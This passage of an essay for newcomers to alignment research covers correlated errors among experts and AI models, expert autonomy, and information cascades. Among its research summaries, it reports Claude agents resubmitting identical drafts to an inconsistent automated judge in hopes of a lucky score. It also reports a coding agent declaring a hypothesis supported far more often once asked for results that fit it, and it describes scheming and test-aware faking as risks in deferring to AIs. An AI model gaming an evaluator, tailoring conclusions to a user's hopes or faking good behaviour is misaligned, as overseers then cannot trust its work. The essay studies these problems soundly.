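Voters are independent if, given the right answer, learning that one voter was wrong doesn't change the chance that another was. Researchers who read the same papers, trained under the same people and use the same tools rarely meet that condition, and even mild dependence keeps the majority's accuracy from approaching 100% as voters are added. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves this for voters who are all equally accurate and equally correlated. In its model, each voter has a hidden score that determines whether they are right, and these scores are correlated across voters. If each voter is right 60% of the time and the correlation between scores is 0.2, the majority is right only about 71% of the time, even with an unlimited number of voters.

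### The effective number of opinions

The effect is easier to calculate with estimates than with votes. Suppose *n* researchers each estimate how many years it will take for AI systems to do most alignment research. Each estimate is the truth plus an error. The errors average out to zero, they all have the same variance σ², and any two of them have correlation *r*. The error of the researchers' average then has variance

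$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the *n* separate errors, and the second from the *n*(*n* − 1) ways of pairing one researcher's error with another's. The average of *m* fully independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

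Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in a 1985 paper on the value of information from dependent sources how to calculate the number of independent sources that would be equally informative. If the correlation between researchers' errors, *r*, is 0.2, then 100 researchers are equivalent to 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent ones. With 1,000 researchers the figure is 4.98, and it can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 5.

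| Researchers | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The ceiling exists because each error has two parts. One part is specific to the researcher, and averaging cancels it. The other part, a fifth of the variance when *r* is 0.2, is shared by everyone and stays in the average however many people join. A field can therefore gain more from making its members' errors less correlated than from adding members. Ten researchers whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth 5.3 independent ones, which is more than a thousand researchers are worth at 0.2.

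The formula assumes that all the researchers are equally reliable and that every pair's errors are equally correlated. Clemen and Winkler also assumed that errors follow a bell curve and that the decision maker knows the correlations. Estimating *r* requires questions with known answers, and alignment has few of them, so 0.2 is only an illustration.

Real fields divide into schools, so it matters how one combines researchers' opinions. Suppose 90 of 100 researchers belong to one school, with errors that correlate at 0.9, and the other ten reached their estimates separately. The plain average of all 100 is worth only 1.4 independent opinions, because the school dominates it. Treating the school as one opinion, with about the same weight as each of the other ten, gives an estimate worth about 11. The newcomer would do better to count the separate routes that led people to interpretability than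 to count the people.

### Checking the same proof

People who share the same evidence can still add to one another's judgment if they assess it independently. Suppose several mathematicians check the same proof, which has an even chance of being correct. None of them would reject a correct proof, but each has a 30% chance of approving an incorrect one. If one of them approves it, the newcomer should be 77% confident that it is correct. If three approve it after checking separately, she should be 97% confident, because any mistakes they made in checking were independent, even though they read the same pages. If the second and third had taken the first one's word, she should have stayed at 77%.

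Separate checking has a limit too. Suppose one flawed proof in ten contains a mistake that anyone with this training would miss. Then no matter how many such people approve the proof, the newcomer's confidence should never exceed about 91%.

If ten people reanalyse the data from one interpretability experiment, they'll probably find any mistake in the code. But if the model used in the experiment was unusual in a way nobody noticed, all ten will draw the same wrong conclusion, and only a new experiment can correct it.

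### Should experts defer to one another?

In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues on similar grounds that laypeople do well to rely on experts, but that experts should keep some independence from one another within their own field, because everyone else relies on their agreement.

He uses "independence" to mean not deferring to others, rather than being isolated from them. An expert who examines a colleague's argument and finds it sound is still autonomous, because the colleague influenced her only indirectly. Autonomy also applies claim by claim, so a marine biologist can make up her own mind about how salmon hatch in Iceland while taking her colleagues' word on most of marine biology.

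Linda Zagzebski, the defender of preemption, argues that a person who trusts her own judgement because she is careful and well placed must, to be consistent, trust others who are equally so. This seems to rule out the autonomy Dellsén asks of experts. He is willing to grant her point about belief, but replies that people who consult an expert often aren't asking what she believes, all things considered. A patient who wants a second opinion wants the second doctor to set the first diagnosis aside and judge from the symptoms and test results. The doctor may privately think her colleague is probably right and still report the diagnosis she would have reached alone. Dellsén uses "expert acceptance" for what a person treats as true when she speaks as an individual expert, and he asks for autonomy only there. So she can act on her all-things-considered belief while giving others an opinion close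 to her independent impression.

He doesn't claim that this makes any single expert more accurate. The benefit is collective, and he offers a proof of it. Let *H* be a hypothesis and let *A* mean that every expert in a group accepts it. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{P(H)\,P(A \mid H)}{P(A)}$$

Dellsén compares two groups of experts, one more autonomous than the other. He assumes that each expert has a counterpart in the other group who is equally likely to accept *H*. The less autonomous experts influence one another, so they accept *H* together more often, and *P*(*A*) is larger for them. He also assumes that if *H* is true, both groups are equally likely to agree on it, so the top of the fraction is the same. Agreement in the less autonomous group is therefore weaker evidence for *H*.

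A 2024 reply in *Episteme* accepts the algebra but rejects the second assumption. The less autonomous group agrees more often overall, so if it agrees no more often on truths, all of its extra agreement must be on falsehoods, which is most of what the proof was supposed to establish.

In a simple example, two experts judge 100 hypotheses, half of which are true. Each accepts 40 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones.

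| Pair of experts | True hypotheses both accept | False hypotheses both accept | Share of joint acceptances that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging separately | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| Dependent, with the extra agreement on falsehoods | 32 | 16 | 67% |
| Dependent, with the extra agreement on truths | 40 | 8 | 83% |

Both dependent pairs accept 48 hypotheses together, so they are equally dependent by Dellsén's measure. Yet agreement is worth less in one pair than between the separate judges, and more in the other. Dellsén offers a weaker version of his assumption, which lets the less autonomous group agree on truths somewhat more often, but the reply shows that it has the same flaw. It concludes that no purely formal proof can succeed, because the fact that two people's opinions vary together implies nothing about whether they vary with the truth. A successful argument also has to specify how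 the group reasons.

The third row of the table matters in practice. An expert may rule out an alternative explanation using a fact her colleague already knew but had never connected with the question. After they talk, they'll agree more often than before, and for a good reason.

The reply proposes a mechanism it calls "critical triangulation" in place of the proof. Other things being equal, a group that examines a hypothesis from a wider range of relevant viewpoints is less likely to accept it by mistake. An expert who accepts a claim on her colleague's word doesn't apply her own skills to it, so any objection that only she would have noticed is missed. This is a reason to want experts to be autonomous and to differ from one another. Three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve may all think for themselves about a policy's effect on unemployment and still overlook what an experimental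 economist or a sociologist would have seen. The reply's conclusion is more modest than Dellsén's. Wider criticism makes false agreement rarer, but it may also make true agreement rarer, so agreement becomes more trustworthy only if false agreement falls faster.

Dellsén's theorem doesn't hold in general, but his advice that experts think for themselves is still right when the alternative is plain copying. Suppose the second expert in the example accepts whatever the first one accepts. They then agree on 40 truths and 20 falsehoods, so their agreement is right 67% of the time, the same as the first expert alone. Copying makes agreement less reliable whenever the experts have some ability to tell truth from falsehood and would have made unrelated mistakes on their own. If their training would have led them both to the same mistakes anyway, telling them to think for themselves doesn't help.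 None of this counts against discussion, since a field may well gain information when its members examine one another's reasons instead of just adopting one another's verdicts.

Dellsén's *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves* starts from a puzzle about who has to make this effort. On almost any public question, a person can find someone at least as reliable as herself, so it is unclear why she should ever work out the answer. One reply is that nobody can acquire understanding second-hand. Dellsén agrees that a student has to see for herself how the parts of an epidemic model fit together, but the student can do that by following her teacher's derivation without asking whether it is true. He also rejects the reply, inspired by John Stuart Mill, that disagreement will eventually lead people to the truth. Practice in reasoning is a better motive, but it leaves open what the practice is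 for.

Dellsén argues that thinking for oneself mainly benefits other people, and that it matters only for those whom others might consult. By that standard, the newcomer has no duty yet to hold her own opinion on whether interpretability will scale. That changes when a younger student asks her advice or a funder asks her to review a proposal, which may happen within a year or two in a field as small as alignment. Dellsén adds that other goods, such as reaching agreement quickly, can outweigh autonomy, but he doesn't say when they do.

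### AI models as common advisers

Researchers who consult the same AI model acquire a new source of shared error, even if they never speak to one another. Suppose 100 researchers have made independent and equally reliable estimates of some quantity, and each then moves a third of the way towards the estimate of an equally reliable model. This improves each researcher's estimate by cutting the variance of its error to five ninths of what it was, so each new estimate is worth 1.8 of the old ones. But any two researchers' errors now have a correlation of 0.2. The average of the new estimates is therefore worth fewer than nine independent opinions, down from 100. If the researchers had written down their own estimates before asking the model, the group could have used all 100 as well as the model's.

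Asking different models would help if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do by comparing several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% from guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

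Flawed questions may explain some of this. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident wrong answers on hard science questions, and it lists flawed questions among the possible causes, along with misconceptions from similar training data. Its sample was only 12 questions that both sides got wrong. Even a real overlap on quiz questions wouldn't show how far models share errors about the future of AI.

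Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap with the same formula that Clemen and Winkler used, crediting it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human readers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

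Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated of all. Kohli estimates that panels of human readers are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, but this comparison is rough because Kohli drew the simulated panels from the same pool of human answers that defined the right answer.

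The effective number also doesn't show how often everyone is wrong at once, which matters for safety. Suppose three advisers are each wrong half the time, and no two of them have correlated errors. If they are independent, all three are wrong on an eighth of the questions. But with the same error rates and zero correlation between each pair, all three could also be wrong on a quarter of the questions, or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and measures the effect on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is based on 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

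Shared mistakes also depend on how often each adviser is wrong to begin with. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two models can accept the same false claim even when their errors are uncorrelated. If each accepts 20% of false claims, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found an even smaller benefit in 15 openly available models. They used probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, and the share of false claims that both accepted fell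 from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

They also describe a check that needs no answer key, which is to ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check can't detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

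### Do AI agents make research more uniform?

Unlike multiple-choice questions, which have one right answer, research problems allow many defensible methods. If everyone's AI agent chose the same methods, a field would lose some of the variety that lets researchers discover their mistakes.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested this by asking whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied using identical data. The human teams' estimates had ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each did the task 20 times from the same instructions. In each run, the agent designed the analysis, wrote and ran the code and drew a conclusion, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs. Alizadeh and colleagues compared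 these runs with 20 randomly chosen human teams.

The agents' analyses varied. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates in its 20 runs and Codex produced 359, while the human teams produced 342. No agent's statistical model exactly matched any human team's. In all three groups, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and both agents usually concluded, as most human teams had, that the data didn't support the hypothesis.

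Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents match or exceed human methodological diversity, but their similarity scores make this less clear for Codex. The scores run from 0, for two analyses with no choices in common, to 1, for identical ones. Two human analyses typically scored about 0.45, as did two by Claude Code, but two by Codex scored 0.70. The agents also resembled each other (0.55) more than either resembled the humans (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex). Both agents varied less than the humans in their choice of countries. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. A field that switched from human teams to these agents might therefore gain variety in its statistical methods but lose some in its samples. This evidence covers one question in one discipline, and because the human study was public, its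 results may have been in the models' training data.

Changing the instructions had a larger effect. When the experimenters asked for the defensible results that best fit the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. For Codex, that share rose only from 15% to 25%. If many researchers hope for the same conclusion and their requests show it, they could all get that conclusion from data that doesn't support it.

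Alignment research offers some direct evidence. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, which stands in for humans supervising systems smarter than themselves. When all nine began without a suggested direction, they soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the strong model train on its own labels. When each began with a different direction, they kept exploring a wider range of approaches, improved faster and ended with a better score. The suggestions were deliberately vague. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, one agent was told it might use interpretability tools and another that it might reweight the data.

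The nine agents could read one another's findings on a shared forum, so their convergence may have come partly from copying. Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team also runs groups of Claude agents, saw convergence without that contact when it repeated two of its projects from scratch. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that both times the new agents arrived at much the same strategies as the old ones. In one project, the agents had to find evidence that AI safety researchers are absorbing Claude's opinions. Both groups had the odd idea of counting how much of a popular testing tool's code Claude had written, although the second group ran on a different Claude model. They produced little other evidence, since most of them found the automated judge inconsistent and resubmitted identical drafts, hoping for a lucky score.

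These studies show that agents with the same origin and instructions tend to have the same ideas, and that a small difference in the instructions can make their ideas more varied. None of the studies measured whether human researchers come to think more alike after consulting the same model.

### When does a model add independent evidence?

Suppose the newcomer asks a model whether her experiment supports her conclusion, and it finds an error in her code. If she looks at the line and sees that it is wrong, it doesn't matter how many other models would have found the error, or whether they were all trained on the same text, because she is relying on a reason she has checked. The same goes for a counterexample or a reference she can read. Dellsén allows experts to influence one another in this indirect way.

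If a researcher asks an AI model whether interpretability will scale and gets only "probably", without reasons, she has at most one more opinion. She may have less, because the model was probably trained on the same papers and forum posts her colleagues read, and adding its answer to theirs would then count those sources twice. If two colleagues change their minds after asking the same model, she should treat much of that change as one piece of evidence.

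Asking the same model again can correct a random slip, but not a misconception. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' output more random, and the nine model judges stayed at about 2.2 effective votes each time. Having them reason step by step before answering lowered the figure to 1.9. A few models from different developers are worth somewhat more than one, but adding more soon helps little. Five of Kohli's judges were already worth nearly 2.0 effective votes.

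A majority vote among models may even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could have known which one without an answer key. More careful weighting can also fail. Kohli gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped, as recommended in the example of the large school, and this helped on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

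Disagreement between models is more informative than their agreement. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of the items where all nine agreed and on 63% of the rest, so a split vote is a good reason to investigate further. The newcomer should also write down her own view first and ask her question neutrally, so that she doesn't mistake an answer that repeats her hopes for a second opinion.

### What deferring to AIs on safety research would require

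Some researchers expect people to do much more than ask AIs for advice. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing AIs virtually all the work of building safer successor systems and the strategic decisions about how fast to proceed. It argues that AI developers may have little choice if they are short of time, but that gaining more time would be much better.

The first requirement is that the AIs aren't scheming, meaning secretly working against the people they appear to serve. The second is that they do good work on vague, conceptually difficult problems whose results nobody can readily check. Redwood Research suggests aiming for judgement about as good as the best human safety experts', sustained over the equivalent of years of work. Developers would establish this by testing the AIs' behaviour, but these tests are informative only if the AIs don't fake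 good behaviour, don't act differently because they recognise a test, and haven't had their training or instructions corrupted by someone hostile. Even then, developers would have to generalise from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. Redwood Research also advises deferring to the least capable systems that can do the job, because these are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee.

These requirements amount to showing that the AIs have good information and good judgement, like Elga's expert forecaster, and are also honest. They are harder to meet than the requirements for trusting a colleague, because the AIs would also design the next systems that people defer to. Redwood Research hopes that AIs that start out good enough will make their successors better, but it admits that nobody knows how good the first ones must be.

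It also notes that the best human experts disagree strongly about what to do, and suggests that the AIs might combine several ways of reasoning. That would help only if those ways led to different mistakes. A thousand copies of one model could divide up a huge amount of work, but their agreement about strategy might be worth little more than one opinion. Wen and colleagues got a wider range of ideas from identical agents by giving them different starting points. Kohli changed the instructions too, but the judges kept making the same mistakes.

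## How can well-informed people agree on something false?

A thousand copies of one model agree because they have the same origin. People with separate evidence and different training can also come to agree on something false, even if each reasons perfectly. This can happen when they choose one after another and each sees what earlier people chose, but not why.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how well-informed people can agree on something false. One of its examples is a paper that a journal has rejected. A referee at a second journal who hears about the rejection should be more inclined to reject the paper too, because he can't judge it perfectly himself. If he rejects it, a referee at a third journal who knows about both rejections has even more reason to do the same. The economist Abhijit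 Banerjee published a similar model in the same year.

### How a cascade starts

Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether to work on a new alignment method, which has an even chance of being promising. Before deciding, each runs a test that is right with probability *p* = 0.7, independently of the other tests. Each can see what the earlier researchers chose, but not their test results. A researcher whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

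1. Ana goes first. She has only her own test, so she adopts the method if the result is positive and rejects it if the result is negative. Everyone after her can work out her result from her choice. Suppose she adopts.
2. Ben is next. If his test is positive, he adopts too. If it is negative, it cancels Ana's, which leaves him at 50%, and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also adopts.
3. The newcomer is third, and her own test is negative. It cancels Ana's, so she has only Ben's choice to go on. He may have had a positive test, or he may have had a negative one and tossed a coin. The first is more likely, so the evidence still slightly favours the method.

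If the method is promising, Ana and Ben both adopt it with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. If it isn't, they both adopt it with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. After her negative test, the newcomer should therefore believe

$$P(\text{promising}) = \frac{0.595 \times 0.3}{0.595 \times 0.3 + 0.195 \times 0.7} \approx 0.57$$

She would have reached 88% with a positive test. She adopts the method either way, so the next researcher can't infer her test result from her choice. He has the same evidence from others as she had, so he ignores his own test too, and so does everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade. The hundredth researcher sees 99 people working on the method, but their choices contain no more evidence than Ana's and Ben's did.

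If Ana and Ben choose differently, which happens 21% of the time, their choices cancel and the newcomer is in the position Ana was in. Each later pair has the same 79% chance of starting a cascade, so after ten researchers the chance that none has started is only about 0.04%. The first pair starts a correct cascade with probability *p*(*p* + 1)/2, which is 0.595, and a wrong one with probability 0.195. The chance that the eventual cascade is right is therefore

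$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)} = \frac{0.595}{0.79} \approx 0.75$$

A whole field of such researchers is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for one researcher working alone. If 101 of them had pooled their test results and followed the majority, they would almost never have been wrong. If researchers who are torn follow their own test instead of tossing a coin, their choices reveal more about their results, and the cascade's chance of being right rises to *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), or 84%.

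| One test is right | Cascade is right (coin toss when torn) | Cascade is right (own test when torn) | Majority of 101 tests is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 60% | 84% |
| 60% | 63% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 75% | 84% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | over 99.99% |

The top row is probably closest to alignment, because researchers have only weak private evidence about far more capable systems. A cascade built on such evidence is little better than a guess, however many people join it.

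Nobody in the example reasons badly. The newcomer is more likely to be right if she ignores her negative test than if she follows it. But when she ignores it, the people after her can't learn from it. The outcome also depends on the order of the results, which is a matter of luck. Everyone adopts the method if the first four results are positive, positive, negative and negative, but rejects it if the same four arrive in reverse order.

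### Better experts, costly tests and finer choices

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) surveys the three decades of theory that followed. One surprising result is that a group can become less accurate when the first person to choose is better informed. Suppose Ana's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is still right 70% of the time. Ben and everyone after him now copy her, whatever their own tests show. The whole field relies on her test and is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when her test was no better than the others. It would do better if she chose later. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which prevents this problem.

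The effect is similar if tests take any effort to run. A negative result would only leave Ben torn, so he gains nothing by testing and will copy Ana instead. The newcomer can work this out and won't run a test either, so their evidence is never collected.

Finer choices help prevent false agreement. If each researcher had to announce a probability, Ana would say 70% after her positive test, Ben would say 50% after a negative one, and the newcomer would say 30% after another. Anyone could recover all three results from those numbers. Banerjee's model is an exception. People in it can choose any point on a scale, but only the exactly right point earns a reward, so a small difference in belief doesn't change what they choose, and they can still herd on a wrong answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that people usually talk in coarse categories, such as saying they like a car without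 saying how much or why. The survey shows that expressed beliefs can cascade too when people report only which side they favour.

### Cascades in the laboratory

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a 1997 experiment. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and another held one "a" and two "b". They picked an urn at random, and six students took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it was. A draw therefore pointed to the right urn two times out of three. Students earned money only for a correct guess, so they gained nothing by agreeing with each other.

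In the basic version, the earlier guesses leaned far enough one way in 56 rounds for a cascade to start, and one did in 41 of them. In some cascades, students settled on the wrong urn after the first few drew misleading balls. In theory, one in five cascades with these urns will be wrong if students follow their own draw when the evidence is evenly balanced.

The students didn't always follow the theory. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that many later studies have found that people give their own evidence too much weight, which can break a cascade. The researchers still expect cascades to form, but with more evidence behind them. People also make the opposite error. In one experiment, traders from the Chicago Board of Trade tended to follow other people's incorrect choices over their own signals.

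Overconfidence of this kind can help the group. If the first ten researchers all trusted only their own tests, later researchers could follow the majority of the ten results and be right about 90% of the time, although each of the ten would be right only 70% of the time. Lewis's modest person would never be one of those ten, though she would benefit from having them in her field.

### Seeing other people's estimates

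People in the urn experiment see only which of two options others chose, but researchers often see more, such as a colleague's forecast. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested whether seeing other people's numbers improves a group's estimate. The study put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, and between rounds saw either nothing, the group's average estimate, or everyone's estimates. Students earned money for being close to the truth, but not for agreeing.

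The result is easier to follow with an identity that Lorenz and colleagues use, in which all errors are squared:

$$\text{error of the average} = \text{average individual error} - \text{diversity}$$

Diversity here is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the true answer is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their average is 110, so its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors average 1,000, and the diversity is 900. If they see each other's guesses and move to 105 and 115, the individual squared errors fall to an average of 125 and the diversity falls to 25, but the average guess is still 110. Each person is now more accurate, but both guesses are too high, and anyone who consulted them would think the answer was well established.

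Similarly, when students in Zurich saw others' estimates, their own became much less diverse and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole was hardly more accurate. The right answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. With the 12 estimates in order, an observer had to include about one more on each side of the middle to enclose the right answer.

Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's answer with a geometric mean, because a few enormous guesses inflated the ordinary average. On the murder question, the true figure was 198, the geometric mean was 174 and the ordinary average was 838. By this measure the group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw only the average. That may have been luck, because most students guessed too low and the inflated average they saw pulled them upwards. The damage was also smaller on easier questions.

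Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found, more hopefully, that social influence can make a group's estimates more accurate. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network (everyone had the same number of contacts), a centralised network (one person was far more visible than the rest) or a control group without contact. People estimated quantities such as the calories in food, and those in the two networks revised their estimates after seeing their contacts' answers. Group estimates improved in the decentralised networks but got worse in the centralised ones.

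The group improved because people who started closer to the truth tended to revise less. Suppose the truth is 100, half the group says 100 and the other half says 140, so the average is 120. If everyone moves halfway to the average, it stays at 120. But if those who said 100 are surer of themselves and don't move, while the others move halfway, the average falls to 115. The group therefore learned from its more accurate members without knowing who they were. In a centralised network, everybody moves towards the person in the middle, who may be one of those who said 140.

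Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. But centralisation can't explain why the two experiments had different results, because the students in Zurich were all equally visible to one another. The findings differ partly because the researchers judged harm differently. Becker and colleagues asked whether the group's average improved, while Lorenz and colleagues also counted it as harm when estimates moved closer together and people became more confident in them.

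The starting estimates also matter. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a simple model to reproduce an earlier experiment, and concludes that whether influence helps depends on how diverse and accurate the group is initially. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq et al., 2020) reanalyses four experiments with 4,002 people and finds that the effect of a network's structure depends on the first estimates.

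Discussion may well improve a field's average opinion, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence that the opinion is reliable. If ten researchers forecast similar dates after months of talking to each other, their forecasts could be better than before but still much less certain than they look.

### Agreeing to protect a reputation

People in a cascade believe, at least weakly, that they are making the right choice. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that people may also copy a choice they think is wrong, because copying makes them look competent. Their model is about managers, but it applies easily to researchers.

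Suppose good researchers' tests tend to agree because they pick up something real, while poor researchers' results are random. A funder can't tell who is good. Ana has adopted the method, and the newcomer's test indicates that it will fail. The newcomer is still safer agreeing with Ana. If she rejects the method, the funder has some reason to think that one of them is a poor researcher, and that she may well be the one. If she adopts it and it fails, she and Ana have failed together, and the funder may conclude that the evidence misled even good researchers.

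New evidence may then change a researcher's private belief without changing her work, until she expects others to change theirs too. Changing the order in which people speak is also a less reliable remedy. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites a model in which letting juniors vote first works poorly when voters care about their reputations.

### Counting one source several times

Unlike the researchers in the cascade model, real people often don't know exactly how much copying has gone on. If three colleagues each tell the newcomer that the method looks promising, without mentioning that they heard it from Ana, the newcomer will count Ana's one test three times.

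Allowing for a shared source can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose Ana says 70%. Ben and another colleague, Dev, each hear her figure, run their own test and say 50%. They could only have come down to 50% if their own tests were negative. That makes one positive test and two negative ones, so the newcomer should say 30%. She can't work this out unless she knows that Ben and Dev had both heard from Ana, and she might instead see one favourable opinion and two neutral ones, and settle on 70%.

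Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by the economist Aislinn Bohren in which some people act on their own evidence and others copy. If people badly underestimate how common copying is, they mistake copied choices for independent evidence and can become certain of something false. If they badly overestimate it, they dismiss even a strong majority as copiers, and the group's opinion keeps swinging back and forth. The group reliably settles on the truth only if its members' guesses about copying are roughly right.

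Well-connected people gain extra influence this way, because their opinions reach the same listener by several routes. The survey also mentions evidence that unfounded claims have spread through the medical literature in chains of citations.

### What breaks a cascade

A cascade among careful reasoners is easy to overturn. Once Ana and Ben have adopted the method, everyone who sees their choices should be 75% confident in it, no matter how many others have adopted it since. If someone then publishes a single negative test of the usual quality, that confidence should fall to 57%. The next researcher whose own test is negative will be only 36% confident and will reject the method, so private evidence affects people's choices again. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that people enforce by punishing deviants, which becomes harder to break the longer it lasts. Agreement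 based on double counting can also become harder to overturn with time, because every new follower adds to people's confidence.

Sharing reasons works better still. If Ben had told the newcomer that his test was negative and that he had tossed a coin, she would have put the method's chances at 30% and rejected it. If everyone shared their tests, a long run of negative results would eventually correct the field's view, even after a bad start. But people leave out part of what convinced them, especially what they heard from others, and according to the 2024 survey a wrong cascade can then still last forever. This can also happen when asking a colleague for her reasons takes a little effort, because at some point copying her becomes more worthwhile than asking.

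People can learn from public results only about the options that someone tries. In the survey's example, one project pays either 1 or −1 and another pays either 2 or −2. If the first looks better at the start and then pays 1, everyone may keep choosing it and never discover that the second would have paid 2. For a research field, this makes wrongly rejecting a method more dangerous than wrongly adopting one, because researchers who use a bad method produce results that may expose it, but once everyone abandons a good method, nobody produces the results that could show the mistake.

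The third remedy is for some people to choose without looking at what others chose. Bikhchandani and colleagues call them "sacrificial lambs" because they give up the benefit of other people's evidence so that their choices reveal their own. Few are needed in the very long run. In one model, the *n*th person sees nobody else's choice with probability 1/*n*, so such people become ever rarer, yet everyone else's chance of being right still approaches certainty. But a field of 100 researchers would have only about five of them under that model, so a small field that wants the benefit soon needs a larger share.

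Whether a group reaches the truth also depends on who observes whom. Theorists call a small group a "royal family" if everyone else observes it but it doesn't observe them. If its early evidence is misleading, the whole population can adopt its mistake, even though the others have plenty of evidence of their own. Groups learn more reliably when no member has much more influence than the others.

### Where research differs from the model

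Pure cascades should be rarer in research than in the urn experiment, where people choose one at a time and can't change their choices. Researchers publish arguments and data along with their conclusions, revisit old decisions, and talk to one another. This helps less when people are too busy to read the arguments, and a newcomer choosing a direction often knows which directions senior researchers have chosen long before she can understand why.

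The model is too optimistic in other ways. It assumes the private tests are independent, so pooling them would reveal the truth, but researchers with the same training may all run the same misleading test. Everyone in the model also has some evidence before choosing, whereas someone new to alignment may have to work on a method for a year before she has any.

The basic model also leaves out how one person's choice changes the rewards for others. A popular approach comes with tools, mentors and perhaps funding, which are good reasons to join even if it is no more likely to succeed than the alternatives. But as more people join, fewer easy discoveries remain, which is a reason to work on something else.

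Agreement alone doesn't show that researchers copied one another. They may have separately examined the same good evidence and reached the right conclusion. Bikhchandani and colleagues say this generally makes the theory hard to test outside the laboratory, and they suggest watching how a group responds to small shocks. If one modest negative result leads dozens of researchers to abandon a method, they probably had little evidence for it beyond one another's choices. If they stay, either their evidence was strong or something other than evidence is keeping them there.

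## What have other sciences gained or lost by agreeing early?

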